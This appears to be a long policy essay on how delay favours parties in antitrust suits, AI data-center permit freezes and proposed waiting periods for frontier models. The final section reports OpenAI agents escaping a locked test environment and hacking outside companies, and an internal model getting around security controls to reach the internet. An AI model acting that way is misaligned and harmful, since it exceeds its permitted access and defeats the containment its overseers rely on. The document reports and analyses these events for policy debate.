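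In September 2025 Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or to ban the payments altogether, but he did forbid exclusive contracts and order Google to share some search data with competitors. "The emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case," he wrote, as quoted in Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case*. New competition thus made the remedy milder, though the finding that Google had broken the law stood. It also broadened the remedy in one respect, since the ban on exclusive contracts covers Google's Gemini chatbot, which did not exist when the government sued. Mehta said he would reconsider a payment ban if competition did not recover. Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025) reports that the final judgment, issued that December, lasts six years.

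Both cases are now before the federal appeals court in Washington, which has not yet ruled on either. The FTC filed its opening brief against Meta in May 2026 and was still pressing the appeal in October, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). In the search case, both sides appealed, and Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that they jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026.

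### What lasting longer is worth

Suppose a company broke the law to keep a monopoly, and each year there is a 15% chance that a new rival ends that monopoly. If the judge looks only at the market on the day of judgment, the company loses only if its monopoly still exists. The chance of that is 72% after a two-year case, 44% after five years, and 12% after thirteen, the length of the IBM case. The 15% is invented, but with any such figure a longer case helps a defendant who did harm.

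The company also makes money from delay, because an injunction does not take back past profits. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the FTC cannot recover money under the provision it used against Meta. If judges decided liability on the facts at the time of filing, as the FTC wants, delay would no longer improve the company's chance of being cleared, but the company would still earn $1 billion for each extra year. Removing that incentive would take fines or damages, such as the triple damages that private plaintiffs can claim.

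In the Texas Office of the Attorney General's *Brief for Texas, Alaska, Arkansas, Colorado, the District of Columbia* (2026), 28 states and the District of Columbia describe subtler ways to exploit the timing. A defendant controls most of the evidence, so it could hand over new data eagerly when its market share is falling and reluctantly when its share is rising. It could also write internal documents with the trial date in mind. The states do not show that Meta did any of this.

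### A remedy for a problem that has gone

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) defends Boasberg's approach. Companies hire, invest and build assuming that a completed merger is final. If the monopoly has disappeared, the Chamber says, breaking up the company "stops nothing; it only destroys years of work." A monopoly's disappearance before trial also shows that competition worked.

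If users can already switch to TikTok, selling Instagram would bring them little new choice, and separating two systems that engineers spent a decade joining would be expensive. These are strong reasons not to break up Meta, but weaker reasons not to find that it broke the law. The states propose that judges decide whether a company broke the law based on the facts at filing, then choose a remedy that suits the present market, which might mean no remedy at all. Judge Mehta did something close to this in the Google case. Other companies would still learn from the finding what the law forbids, although the Chamber replies that Congress gave the FTC power to stop violations, "not to send messages."

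The statute's wording supports the Chamber more than the policy does. In 2021 the FTC itself asked Congress to add the words "has violated," and the House agreed but the Senate did not act. A bill introduced in July 2026 would add them. The FTC can still pursue past conduct in its own administrative proceedings, so Boasberg's reading does not protect every old violation.

The Chamber also argues that the FTC can deal with delay by asking for a preliminary injunction. An injunction works well when a merger hasn't closed, because it can keep the two companies apart. But by 2020 Facebook had owned Instagram for eight years, and a temporary order could have limited further integration but could hardly have restored an independent rival.

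### How to tell which side time favors

When a case begins, the best clue to who will gain from delay is what each side may do while the case is pending. Meta kept Instagram throughout the FTC's antitrust case, and Cape Wind's opponents kept turbines out of Nantucket Sound while their lawsuits continued. A preliminary injunction can reverse the advantage, so the side that delay hurts should seek one early, and judges should rule on such requests quickly.

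A month's delay also costs some parties more than others. Revolution Wind's owners were losing about $70 million a month, far more than the government was spending on lawyers. Deadlines can matter more than running costs, since Cape Wind could have survived another year of legal bills but not the loss of its contracts. An opponent who knows when a developer's contracts expire only has to keep the case going until then.

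Who gains from delay depends partly on the date of the facts that will decide the case. If judges look at present conditions, delay helps the side that expects conditions to change in its favor, especially if it can help change them. Who gains also depends on whether the winner is compensated for the wait. A judge can require a plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction to post a bond that covers the defendant's losses, but in environmental cases the bond is often nominal, so a developer who wins after such an injunction usually cannot recover the cost of the delay.

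| Dispute | Position while the case ran | What changed during the wait | Whom time favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cape Wind | Nothing built | Power contracts lapsed | Opponents |
| Revolution Wind | Work stopped, then resumed under an injunction | Idle costs rose | The government, until the injunction |
| IBM | IBM kept its business intact | Smaller computers spread | IBM |
| Meta | Meta kept Instagram and WhatsApp | TikTok grew, and Meta's apps came to resemble it | Meta |
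| Google search | Google kept its default contracts until the remedy | Chatbots became competitors | Google, in part |

The parties' requests are also evidence of who gains from delay. A side probably expects delay to hurt it if it asks the court to move faster, and to help it if it keeps seeking extensions. In the search appeal, Google and the Justice Department jointly asked the court to move quickly, which suggests that neither is confident the next change in the market will help it.

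## Permit freezes on AI data centers, 2025–2026

A data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), while the median environmental lawsuit in the Breakthrough Institute's figures spent 19 months in court. A developer who breaks ground can therefore finish before a judge rules, so opponents have asked officials to stop issuing permits.

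Many officials agreed. Davis and Olson (2026), in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, charted 173 new data center moratoriums in the United States in June 2026, compared with eight in June 2025. By August, local governments had passed more than 530 laws banning or restricting data centers, a count from the news site Heatmap that appears in Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?*

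### Why opponents chose permits

Concern about power prices comes from how utilities pay for the grid. A large data center may need new lines and substations, and unless regulators decide otherwise, the utility can spread the cost over all its customers. Fortune (2026) quotes a resident, Lorraine McAvoy, who said the bill goes to "the consumers of the utility" and not to the developer. Residents can object before the state commission that sets rates, but those hearings are technical and held far from where they live.

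Water is a more local worry because data centers that use it for cooling often share a supply with their neighbors. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that developers promote closed-loop systems that reuse water, but critics say even these can strain a local supply at the scale of a big AI campus. Some developers also plan their own gas plants because the grid cannot connect them soon enough, and these plants face opposition too.

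People who fear AI itself have fewer places to object. A county cannot control how a San Francisco company trains a model, but it can refuse the company a building permit. Denning (2026), in *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance*, lists AI's threat to jobs, along with power bills, land and water, among the reasons more than 70% of Americans oppose data center construction in their area.

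Opponents of AI data centers need to agree only that a permit should be delayed, even if they disagree about what should end the delay. Someone worried about electricity bills might accept a rule that makes data centers pay for their own grid equipment, and someone worried about water might accept a limit on withdrawals, but neither measure would satisfy someone who wants AI stopped.

The movement grew quickly in 2026. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, reports in *Q1 2026* (2026) that legislators filed more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of the year, and that members of both parties proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states. Maine came within one House vote of passing the first statewide moratorium. By the middle of the year, the project had found 843 opposition groups, in every state but Hawaii.

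### How a moratorium works

Towns and counties regulate land under powers granted by the state. To impose a moratorium, a local board passes an ordinance that bars staff from accepting or approving applications for a certain kind of building, usually for a set period while planners write permanent rules. A governor can order state agencies to hold their own permits, and a legislature can do the same by statute. Developers cannot lawfully build until they receive the permit. Projects that already have their permits usually continue, since many states protect builders who have relied on a permit.

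Developers cannot count on compensation for the wait. The Supreme Court's Lake Tahoe ruling of 2002 let a 32-month halt stand without any.

### New York

New York's moratorium was the first to cover a whole state, according to CBS News' *New York enacts country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). In June 2026 the legislature passed a one-year halt to state permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more. Governor Kathy Hochul did not act on the bill, but on July 14 she signed Executive Order No. 62, which applies to data centers of 50 megawatts or more. Fifty megawatts is roughly the power that 50,000 homes use.

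*New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), written by the law firm Davis Polk for its clients, explains the terms. The Department of Environmental Conservation must hold every application for a discretionary permit, meaning one that calls for officials' judgment, unless it found the application complete before July 14. Developers can still get permits from local governments, routine registrations, and coverage under general permits, which officials give to anyone who qualifies. The order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. When Hochul signed it, data centers needing nearly 12 gigawatts were waiting to connect to the state's grid, and more than eight of those gigawatts had joined the queue in 2025.

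In the meantime, the Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, must write a generic environmental impact statement, a single study of the energy demand, water use, air pollution and noise of data centers in general. The state's development agency had 60 days to publish guidance on what towns should ask of developers, such as local hiring and money for child care. A working group on grid connections had 90 days to report, and the conservation department has a year to say whether the rules on water withdrawal need changing.

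The governor's office described a pause of "up to one year" in its press release, WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*. But Davis Polk told clients that their applications were on hold indefinitely, because the moratorium lasts until the Department of Public Service submits the final study and its findings. The year is an estimate of how long the study will take, so the moratorium will last longer if the study is late. This condition is still easier to meet than the one in California's nuclear law, because the department has to finish a study but nobody has to find that data centers are harmless.

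In November, 24 environmental groups, including Earthjustice, told the state that its draft plan for the study dealt mainly with how data centers connect to the grid and neglected energy bills, air, water and noise, according to their press release, readMedia's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026). Hochul's order lists most of those subjects. If the groups are right and the plan does not change, New York will lift its moratorium without learning much of what it stopped permits to study.

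### Texas and Oregon

Texas is the largest American market for data centers, and in November 2025 Governor Greg Abbott still wanted it to be the "epicenter of AI development." *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) describes how his position changed as his reelection approached. In June 2026 Abbott told regulators to make data centers pay the full cost of the grid equipment they need. On August 3 he stopped new grid connections until the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the nonprofit that runs the state's grid, had audited the data centers that wanted one.

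Developers could still plan to burn gas on site, which requires an air permit but no grid connection. On September 21, Abbott blocked this option too by ordering the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to issue no permits to data centers until ERCOT and the state's water planning board had finished auditing their power use, water use, ownership, tax breaks and effects on neighbors. He wrote that the commission would need the results when deciding on later applications.

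Within a month, two watchdog groups, FracTracker and Public Citizen, had found 35 permitting actions by the commission since the order. According to *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026), officials had fast-tracked or assigned engineers to 14 applications, approved stormwater coverage for 11 projects, certified emissions estimates for seven and issued public notice for three. Abbott's press secretary replied that the pause applied to approvals, not processing, and that "no permits have been approved."

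That defense works for most of the 35 but not for the stormwater approvals, which allow a builder to start clearing and grading land. *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits* (Foxhall, 2026) reported that the day after the groups published their findings, the commission said it had suspended the stormwater permits they had identified. The commission then shut down its automated filing system and required paper applications that staff would review. The suspended permits had probably gone through without any official deciding to grant them.

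The freeze lasted less than eight weeks. On November 13 Abbott's office notified the commission that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centers affect communities, and the commission resumed its normal reviews. AP's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reported the news nationally on November 18.

ERCOT had not finished the audit. By November 5 it had replies from 93% of 465 projects, enough for a meaningful analysis, but it planned to file its findings on December 10, according to *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (The Gilmer Mirror, 2026, reprinted from the Texas Tribune). Abbott had also asked about subjects other than community impact. The freeze had a task and an exit condition, as a useful pause should, but the governor's office treated collecting the answers as completing the review. Officials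 are therefore deciding on permits before seeing the findings they were waiting for.

Abbott had lost the election ten days before that notice. The winner, Gina Hinojosa, promised to keep approvals paused until legislators pass new laws, so the freeze may return after she takes office in January. Developers have about two months before then to get their permits.

Oregon had already stopped data centers on state land, and on October 9 it extended the freeze to air and water-discharge permits until July 1, 2027, according to Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*. Both parties' candidates for governor favored a pause, so the election was unlikely to shorten it. A freeze with a fixed end date is easier to plan around than one that lasts until a study or audit is finished. A project that needs its air permit in the fall of 2027 may not be delayed.

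### How much the freezes have held up

The most quoted figure comes from Data Center Watch, which counted at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. It had counted 48 projects worth $156 billion in all of 2025, according to Fortune (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, it counted 45 projects worth $68 billion.

SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimated a much smaller effect. In September it estimated that 1.5 of the roughly 20 gigawatts planned in places with local restrictions would be late. In October it put the delayed capacity at about 2.3 of 21 gigawatts, all in three projects and not counting the Texas freeze, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*.

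| What the count covers | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that local opposition blocked or delayed, January–March 2026 | 75 projects, about $130 billion | How long each delay lasted |
| The same, April–June 2026 | 45 projects, $68 billion | How long each delay lasted |
| Planned capacity under local restrictions, September 2026 | 1.5 of about 20 gigawatts likely to be late | Projects blocked where there was no moratorium |
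| The same, October 2026 | 2.3 of about 21 gigawatts likely to be late | The same, and the Texas freeze |
| New moratoriums, June 2026 | 173 | Whether any project was waiting |

Data Center Watch adds up the value of every project that opposition of any kind has held up, so a short delay counts as much as a cancellation. Fortune reports that opponents killed more than 20 projects in the first quarter, so most of the 75 projects were probably only delayed. Delays can also end quickly. In Saline, Michigan, construction of a $16 billion data center began weeks after residents voted against it.

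Dollar totals are also hard to convert into computing capacity. If the announced prices cover only buildings and power equipment, at perhaps $12 billion a gigawatt, $130 billion would pay for about 11 gigawatts. If they include the chips, at perhaps $50 billion a gigawatt, it would pay for less than three.

SemiAnalysis starts with the map of moratoriums and estimates whether each project in the areas they cover will open later than planned. This is closer to what someone interested in AI's progress needs to know. But it misses projects that a town council refused outright or that a developer dropped before choosing a site. The September and October estimates are also sensitive to single projects, since three projects account for the whole delay.

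SemiAnalysis also has a stake in this debate, because it sells its forecasts and has spent much of the year attacking claims that the buildout is failing. Its forecast of total construction is high, too. Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, expect 50 gigawatts of new capacity worldwide in 2027, while Brad Gerstner, an investor they criticize, expected about 25. If American construction also reached only half the forecast 38 gigawatts, the 2.3 gigawatts would be 12% of the total instead of 6%.

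In their Axios article of October 31, Davis and Olson found that construction was surging despite local opposition, which is consistent with the direction SemiAnalysis reported. The article is more useful for checking the number of moratoriums than their effect. The value of blocked and delayed projects, by Data Center Watch's figures, fell by nearly half in the same quarter that ended with 173 new moratoriums in one month. Many of those moratoriums probably covered places where nobody had applied to build.

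Opponents do not cause every data center delay. Denning cites an estimate by the analytics firm Currence that perhaps half the projects due in 2026 would be late, largely because they could not get electricity. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) traces a similar claim to a Bloomberg article about the industry's dependence on Chinese electrical parts.

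### Why most freezes miss, and why 2028 is different

A freeze delays a project only if it covers the project's location and a permit the project needs while the freeze is in force. Local moratoriums apply within one town or county, so a developer who has not yet bought land can look in the next one. New York's order covers the whole state but not local permits, general permits or projects below 50 megawatts. Barkin and colleagues found that most of the capacity in restricted areas either had some legal protection or would not need the frozen approval until after the pause ended.

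Construction times explain the difference between 2027 and 2028. A data center due in December 2027 that takes 18 months to build had to start by June 2026, just as the wave of moratoriums arrived. About three-quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts due in 2027 in the 20 biggest states is already under construction, according to Barkin and colleagues. A project due in 2028 that needed a permit in June 2026 and ran into a one-year moratorium can start in June 2027 and still finish on time, in December 2028. But any extension of the moratorium, or a slow decision on the permit afterward, pushes it into 2029.

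SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add 62.2 gigawatts in 2028, and developers have not started building most of it. Texas accounts for close to 30%, or about 18 gigawatts, which is why Barkin and colleagues called a long Texas freeze the biggest single risk to their forecast. They wrote that two weeks before the freeze ended. If Hinojosa restores the freeze in January and keeps it until the legislative session closes on May 31, it would last a little over four months. If she keeps it until new laws take effect in late summer, it would last seven or eight months.

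In the ten governors' races that Barkin and colleagues followed, nine of the 20 nominees wanted a pause and the other 11 wanted conditions, with each position split about evenly between the parties. SemiAnalysis worries much less about conditions than about pauses. A developer can pay for a substation or change a cooling design and keep building, but cannot build if the state has stopped issuing permits.

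### Developers go to court

In August 2026 the developer DC Blox sued Nashville over a zoning moratorium that stopped it from building next to the city zoo. Another company sued Wixom, Michigan, and the real estate firm Thor Equities is suing Urbana, Ohio, for rejecting its project. Heatmap's *Data Center Moratoria Are ‘Unconstitutional,’ Lawsuits Claim* (2026) describes these federal cases, which rest mostly on two constitutional arguments.

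A developer can argue that a freeze violates due process, which forbids a government to take away property without fair procedure, but it has to show that it had property to lose. A company that already has a building permit has a strong claim, while one that only hopes to get a permit usually does not. The other argument is equal protection, which forbids a government to treat similar landowners differently without a reason. Courts normally accept any plausible reason for an economic rule, and a data center's demand for power is an obvious one.

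Lawyers at Vorys, the firm representing Thor, advised in April that such claims are stronger when a government singles out data centers without a factual basis or acts mainly under political pressure. If judges agree, a moratorium tied to a real study will be easier to defend in court than one without a study, which gives towns a legal reason to use the pause to do one.

In an early ruling on the first argument, a federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a developer's challenge to a moratorium, partly because the company had been inconsistent about what kind of property interest it was claiming, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The judge dismissed the case without prejudice, so the company can correct its complaint and sue again.

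Developers may not need to win in court to end a moratorium. Hill County passed the first countywide moratorium in Texas in May 2026. The company behind an $80 million project sued within weeks, and the county had dropped its ban by mid-July. The county's position was weak because Texas counties have very little zoning power. But Daniel Metzger of Columbia Law School's Sabin Center told Heatmap that such suits are fairly cheap to bring and expensive for local governments to defend. A small county facing a long case has the same reason to give up as Cape Wind's lenders did.

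### Oversight and the time to write it

*Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (Turner Lee and West, 2026) states the main policy criticism in its title. A moratorium on new buildings does nothing about the bills, noise or water use from existing data centers. When it ends, new projects face the old rules unless governments have written new ones. The Georgetown Climate Center, which calls moratoriums a "blunt policy instrument," suggests that governments could address many complaints beforehand through openness, consultation and conservation measures.

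Hochul replies that the state needs the pause to write those rules. If New York kept issuing permits during its study, much of the 12 gigawatts in the queue could get approval under the standards the study is supposed to replace. Developers who expected stricter rules would also have a reason to hurry.

The case for a pause is stronger for decisions about sites, water and on-site power than for electricity prices, although those prices drive much of the opposition. Regulators can change the rates a data center pays after it opens, so mistakes about power bills are partly reversible. They cannot easily move a gas plant away from a neighborhood or a data center off a depleted aquifer.

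A pause also helps only if the people using it can make the rules. In July the chair of the Texas utility commission asked the legislature for more authority over data centers. The legislature does not meet until January 12, so the fall freeze could produce information but no new law. Hinojosa's version would last until legislators act, which fits the legislative calendar better but depends on their agreeing.

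Some rules are emerging without a permit freeze. Barkin and colleagues expect developers to end up paying for the grid equipment they need with or without one, and note that Amazon and Google have begun to drop the secrecy agreements they used to ask local officials to sign. The threat of a freeze may have encouraged these changes, but nobody has measured by how much.

### What the freezes can do to AI

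According to SemiAnalysis's October figures, the freezes outside Texas delayed about 6% of the capacity that the United States will add in 2027, or about three weeks of construction. That overstates the effect on AI, because much of the capacity will open later. Ontiveros and colleagues also expect that chips could become scarcer than buildings. In that case, a company that loses a site could install its chips at another, so the freeze would change where computing happens but have little effect on the total amount.

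A larger effect is possible in 2028. Barkin and colleagues calculated that if every candidate who wanted a pause won, their states would contain about 30 gigawatts of capacity planned for that year. If half of that capacity were delayed until 2029, the country would still add about 47 gigawatts in 2028, more than the 38 expected in 2027. If all of it were delayed, the country would add about 32, and the buildout would slow for the first time in years. Delaying all of it would take long freezes in several big states at once, and companies would respond by building elsewhere.

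Having fewer data centers would slow AI less than proportionally, because training keeps getting more efficient. At the slowest rate that Barnett cites, the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, developers with half the computing power they had planned on would reach that capability less than eight months late. The delay could be longer, because the experiments that make training more efficient run on the same computers.

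Officials also learn nothing about the risks of AI models from the freezes. New York is studying power, water, air and noise, and ERCOT asked Texas developers about electricity and tax breaks. These subjects make sense for agencies that regulate land and utilities, and residents may well get lower bills and better-placed data centers from the work. But a pause would not answer the questions of opponents who fear the models themselves, and companies would keep training models in their existing data centers while it lasted.

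## Waiting periods for frontier AI models

To slow AI models themselves, and not only data center construction, a government or company has to add a wait at some point between planning a model and using it. In the second half of 2026, employees and executives of the AI companies began asking for such waits, and Anthropic imposed some on itself.

Most of these proposals target recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. When a company uses each new model to help build its successor, the successor arrives sooner, and researchers have less time to find out whether the previous model was safe.

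### From the employees' letter to the first delays

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier." They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

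Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatures on the open letter. Senior executives also signed, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. It was fairly easy to sign because its signatories asked only for preparation. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found the wording too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once.

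In September Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive and one of the signatories, went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down now. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation, and that the OpenAI agents had attacked targets nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with equally bad aims could take over much of the internet.

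His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, was more specific. It outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and broader powers to pace the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company that trained a model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and a government agency could make the wait much longer.

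Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on improving future models. It has also moved the start of its next pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Anthropic will use the time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well its behavior matches what its developers intend, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

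Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the training delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's delay in September, by contrast, followed an incident in which an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. On the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits, to be adjusted over time, on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

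### Approval and blocking powers in Congress

The companies' waits are voluntary, so a company can shorten them whenever it likes. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major proposals from members of Congress as of early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

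| Proposal | Status | Main power over timing |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026, since revised | Government can block a dangerous model; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff | Company needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government can also limit how fast capabilities grow |

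The FRONTIER Act, the least prescriptive of the three, was introduced with sponsors from both parties (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The MONITOR Act would set up a licensing system, so the wait would last until officials approved the model, much like the FDA's approval process for new drugs.

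Requiring approval before release may not address self-improvement, because a company can use an unreleased model in its own research. Amodei therefore wants the government to be able to block internal training and use as well as sales. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to his speed limit because it would let officials directly restrict the growth of capabilities. It would also put government evaluators inside the companies, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

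### How far AI advances during a wait

One way to judge a waiting period is to compare it with the speed of AI progress. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take skilled people. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this length was doubling about every 110 days on mostly software tasks. Public models had reached up to 27 hours.

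A wait of w days would normally span w/110 doublings, so the task length would grow by a factor of 2^(w/110).

| Wait | Doublings | A 27-hour task length would grow to |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.13 | about 30 hours |
| Six weeks | 0.4 | about 35 hours |
| 60 to 90 days | 0.55 to 0.8 | about 40 to 48 hours |
| Nine months | 2.5 | about 150 hours |

The nine-month figure comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, which suggested that companies use only models at least that old for AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI to develop much more slowly, published it in August. By the same arithmetic, if METR's trend continued, task length would double five times in the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act took effect, making tasks 32 times as long.

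These figures show roughly how much progress a complete stop of each length would postpone. Anthropic's waits do not stop its research, and their effect on progress can be much smaller, or larger if a wait applies to every new model.

### Why a six-week delay may cost only days

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this estimate is probably slightly low.

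The delay applies only to one pretraining run. Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments and improving the current model, and they can use what they learn during the six weeks when the run starts in January. The resulting model should be better than one started in November.

The company loses six weeks' use of the new model in its own work. If the model would have made research 6% faster, the company loses 42 × 0.06, or about 2.5 days of research. If the model would have made research 50% faster, it loses 21 days. The estimated loss is therefore small only if the new model would add little to what researchers can do without it in the meantime.

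This sum is a simplification. The project gets its own figure from a computer model in which AI does a growing share of AI research, which speeds up the development of later AI models. The forecasters run the model with and without a policy, under a wide range of uncertain assumptions, and compare when AI reaches a given level. Their figure of 2 to 3 days is the middle of the resulting range.

The 14-day wait looks more important in the same forecasting model if a company applies it to every new AI model. Lifland expects it to delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's model to estimate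 the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

A repeated wait can therefore delay progress by more than its own length, because each late model also delays the next. The effect is still limited, since researchers always have a model that is only slightly older. The simplest case assumes that AI does all the research and that progress is proportional to the ability of the model in use. With a wait of W, capability at any moment grows at a rate set by the model from W earlier. The growth rate r then satisfies

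r × e^(rW) = k,

where k is the growth rate with no wait. For a doubling time of 3.6 months and a 60-day wait, the doubling time rises to about 4.8 months. A year's progress then takes 16 months, which is close to Gould and Bostock's result. The match depends on choosing a span of one year, and the formula leaves out human researchers and computing power. But it shows why the wait makes progress slower and does not stop it.

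All these estimates depend on how much AI speeds up AI research, which is uncertain. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, changed one assumption in a model based on the project's, letting AI improve more slowly at the parts of research whose results are hard to check. This moved the model's date for AI outperforming top experts at almost everything from June 2027 to February 2029. If AI speeds up research less than the project expects, a wait on research use will also delay progress less. A wait delays progress most when progress would otherwise be fastest, which is also when people most want the time.

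A government could slow progress more by limiting computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models better methods as the result of experiments that need computing power, so halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, which would leave at most 5% for improving their own models. Auditors would have to check that companies were not disguising capabilities research as something else.

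### What safety researchers could do with the time

Amodei's case for waiting depends on what researchers could learn in the extra time. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to show the behavior that worries researchers now. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so people can study these problems directly. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

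This argument combines learning by doing with learning by waiting. Companies first had to build models capable enough to misbehave, and researchers can now learn from them without building stronger ones. The argument is plausible, especially for security, where engineers already know how to find and fix many faults. It is weaker for dangers that will appear only in stronger models. Researchers would learn less about those dangers from a long wait with today's models than from a short wait with each new one.

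The AI Futures Project argues that a fixed cap on computing provides most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. That time would be more useful later, when the danger is greater and stronger models can help with safety research. A waiting period for each new model does better here because it takes up a larger share of the calendar as generations get closer together.

Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei's own proposals would not provide the year or two he wants. They put the gain from a 60-day wait at four months. Amodei could reply that an agency would have the power to extend the wait, but it would do so only if someone had evidence that an extension was needed.

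### Objections that the waits are too short

Olle Häggström, who has long wanted AI companies to stop, compares AI development to driving toward the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He had thought Amodei was offering to slow down from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour, but after reading the second essay he concluded that the offer was to slow only to 85. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that there may be only six more generations of models before the most dangerous stage. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days.

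Other critics want a full halt with a condition for ending it. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. A 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. More than 50,000 people had signed it when CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement led by the United States and China to limit the size of training runs and ban dangerous research. Inspectors would have to verify compliance, since neither country trusts the other.

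Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. If those fail, he thinks American companies should resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable," because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI has great benefits. He also thinks companies can build powerful AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

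Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how hard the safety problem is. Amodei believes careful work can make the risks very small. Lifland believes this would take many years of slower progress and so would need an international agreement. If Lifland is right, a 14-day waiting period is practice at best. He still counts that practice as a benefit, because companies would learn how to run a waiting period before they needed a long one.

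Waiting would also delay benefits to the public, among which the Institute for Progress (IFP) lists faster economic growth and new cures. IFP proposes that companies shift resources away from automated AI research only if that research passes a threshold of danger. This rule would delay nothing if the danger never came, but it would work only if someone could measure the threshold before companies passed it. Amodei's version would delay benefits less than a ban on release, because customers could use a new model during the 60 to 90 days when the company could not use it to build the next one.

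### Rivals and sudden catch-up

Axios compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone slowed down. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a race.

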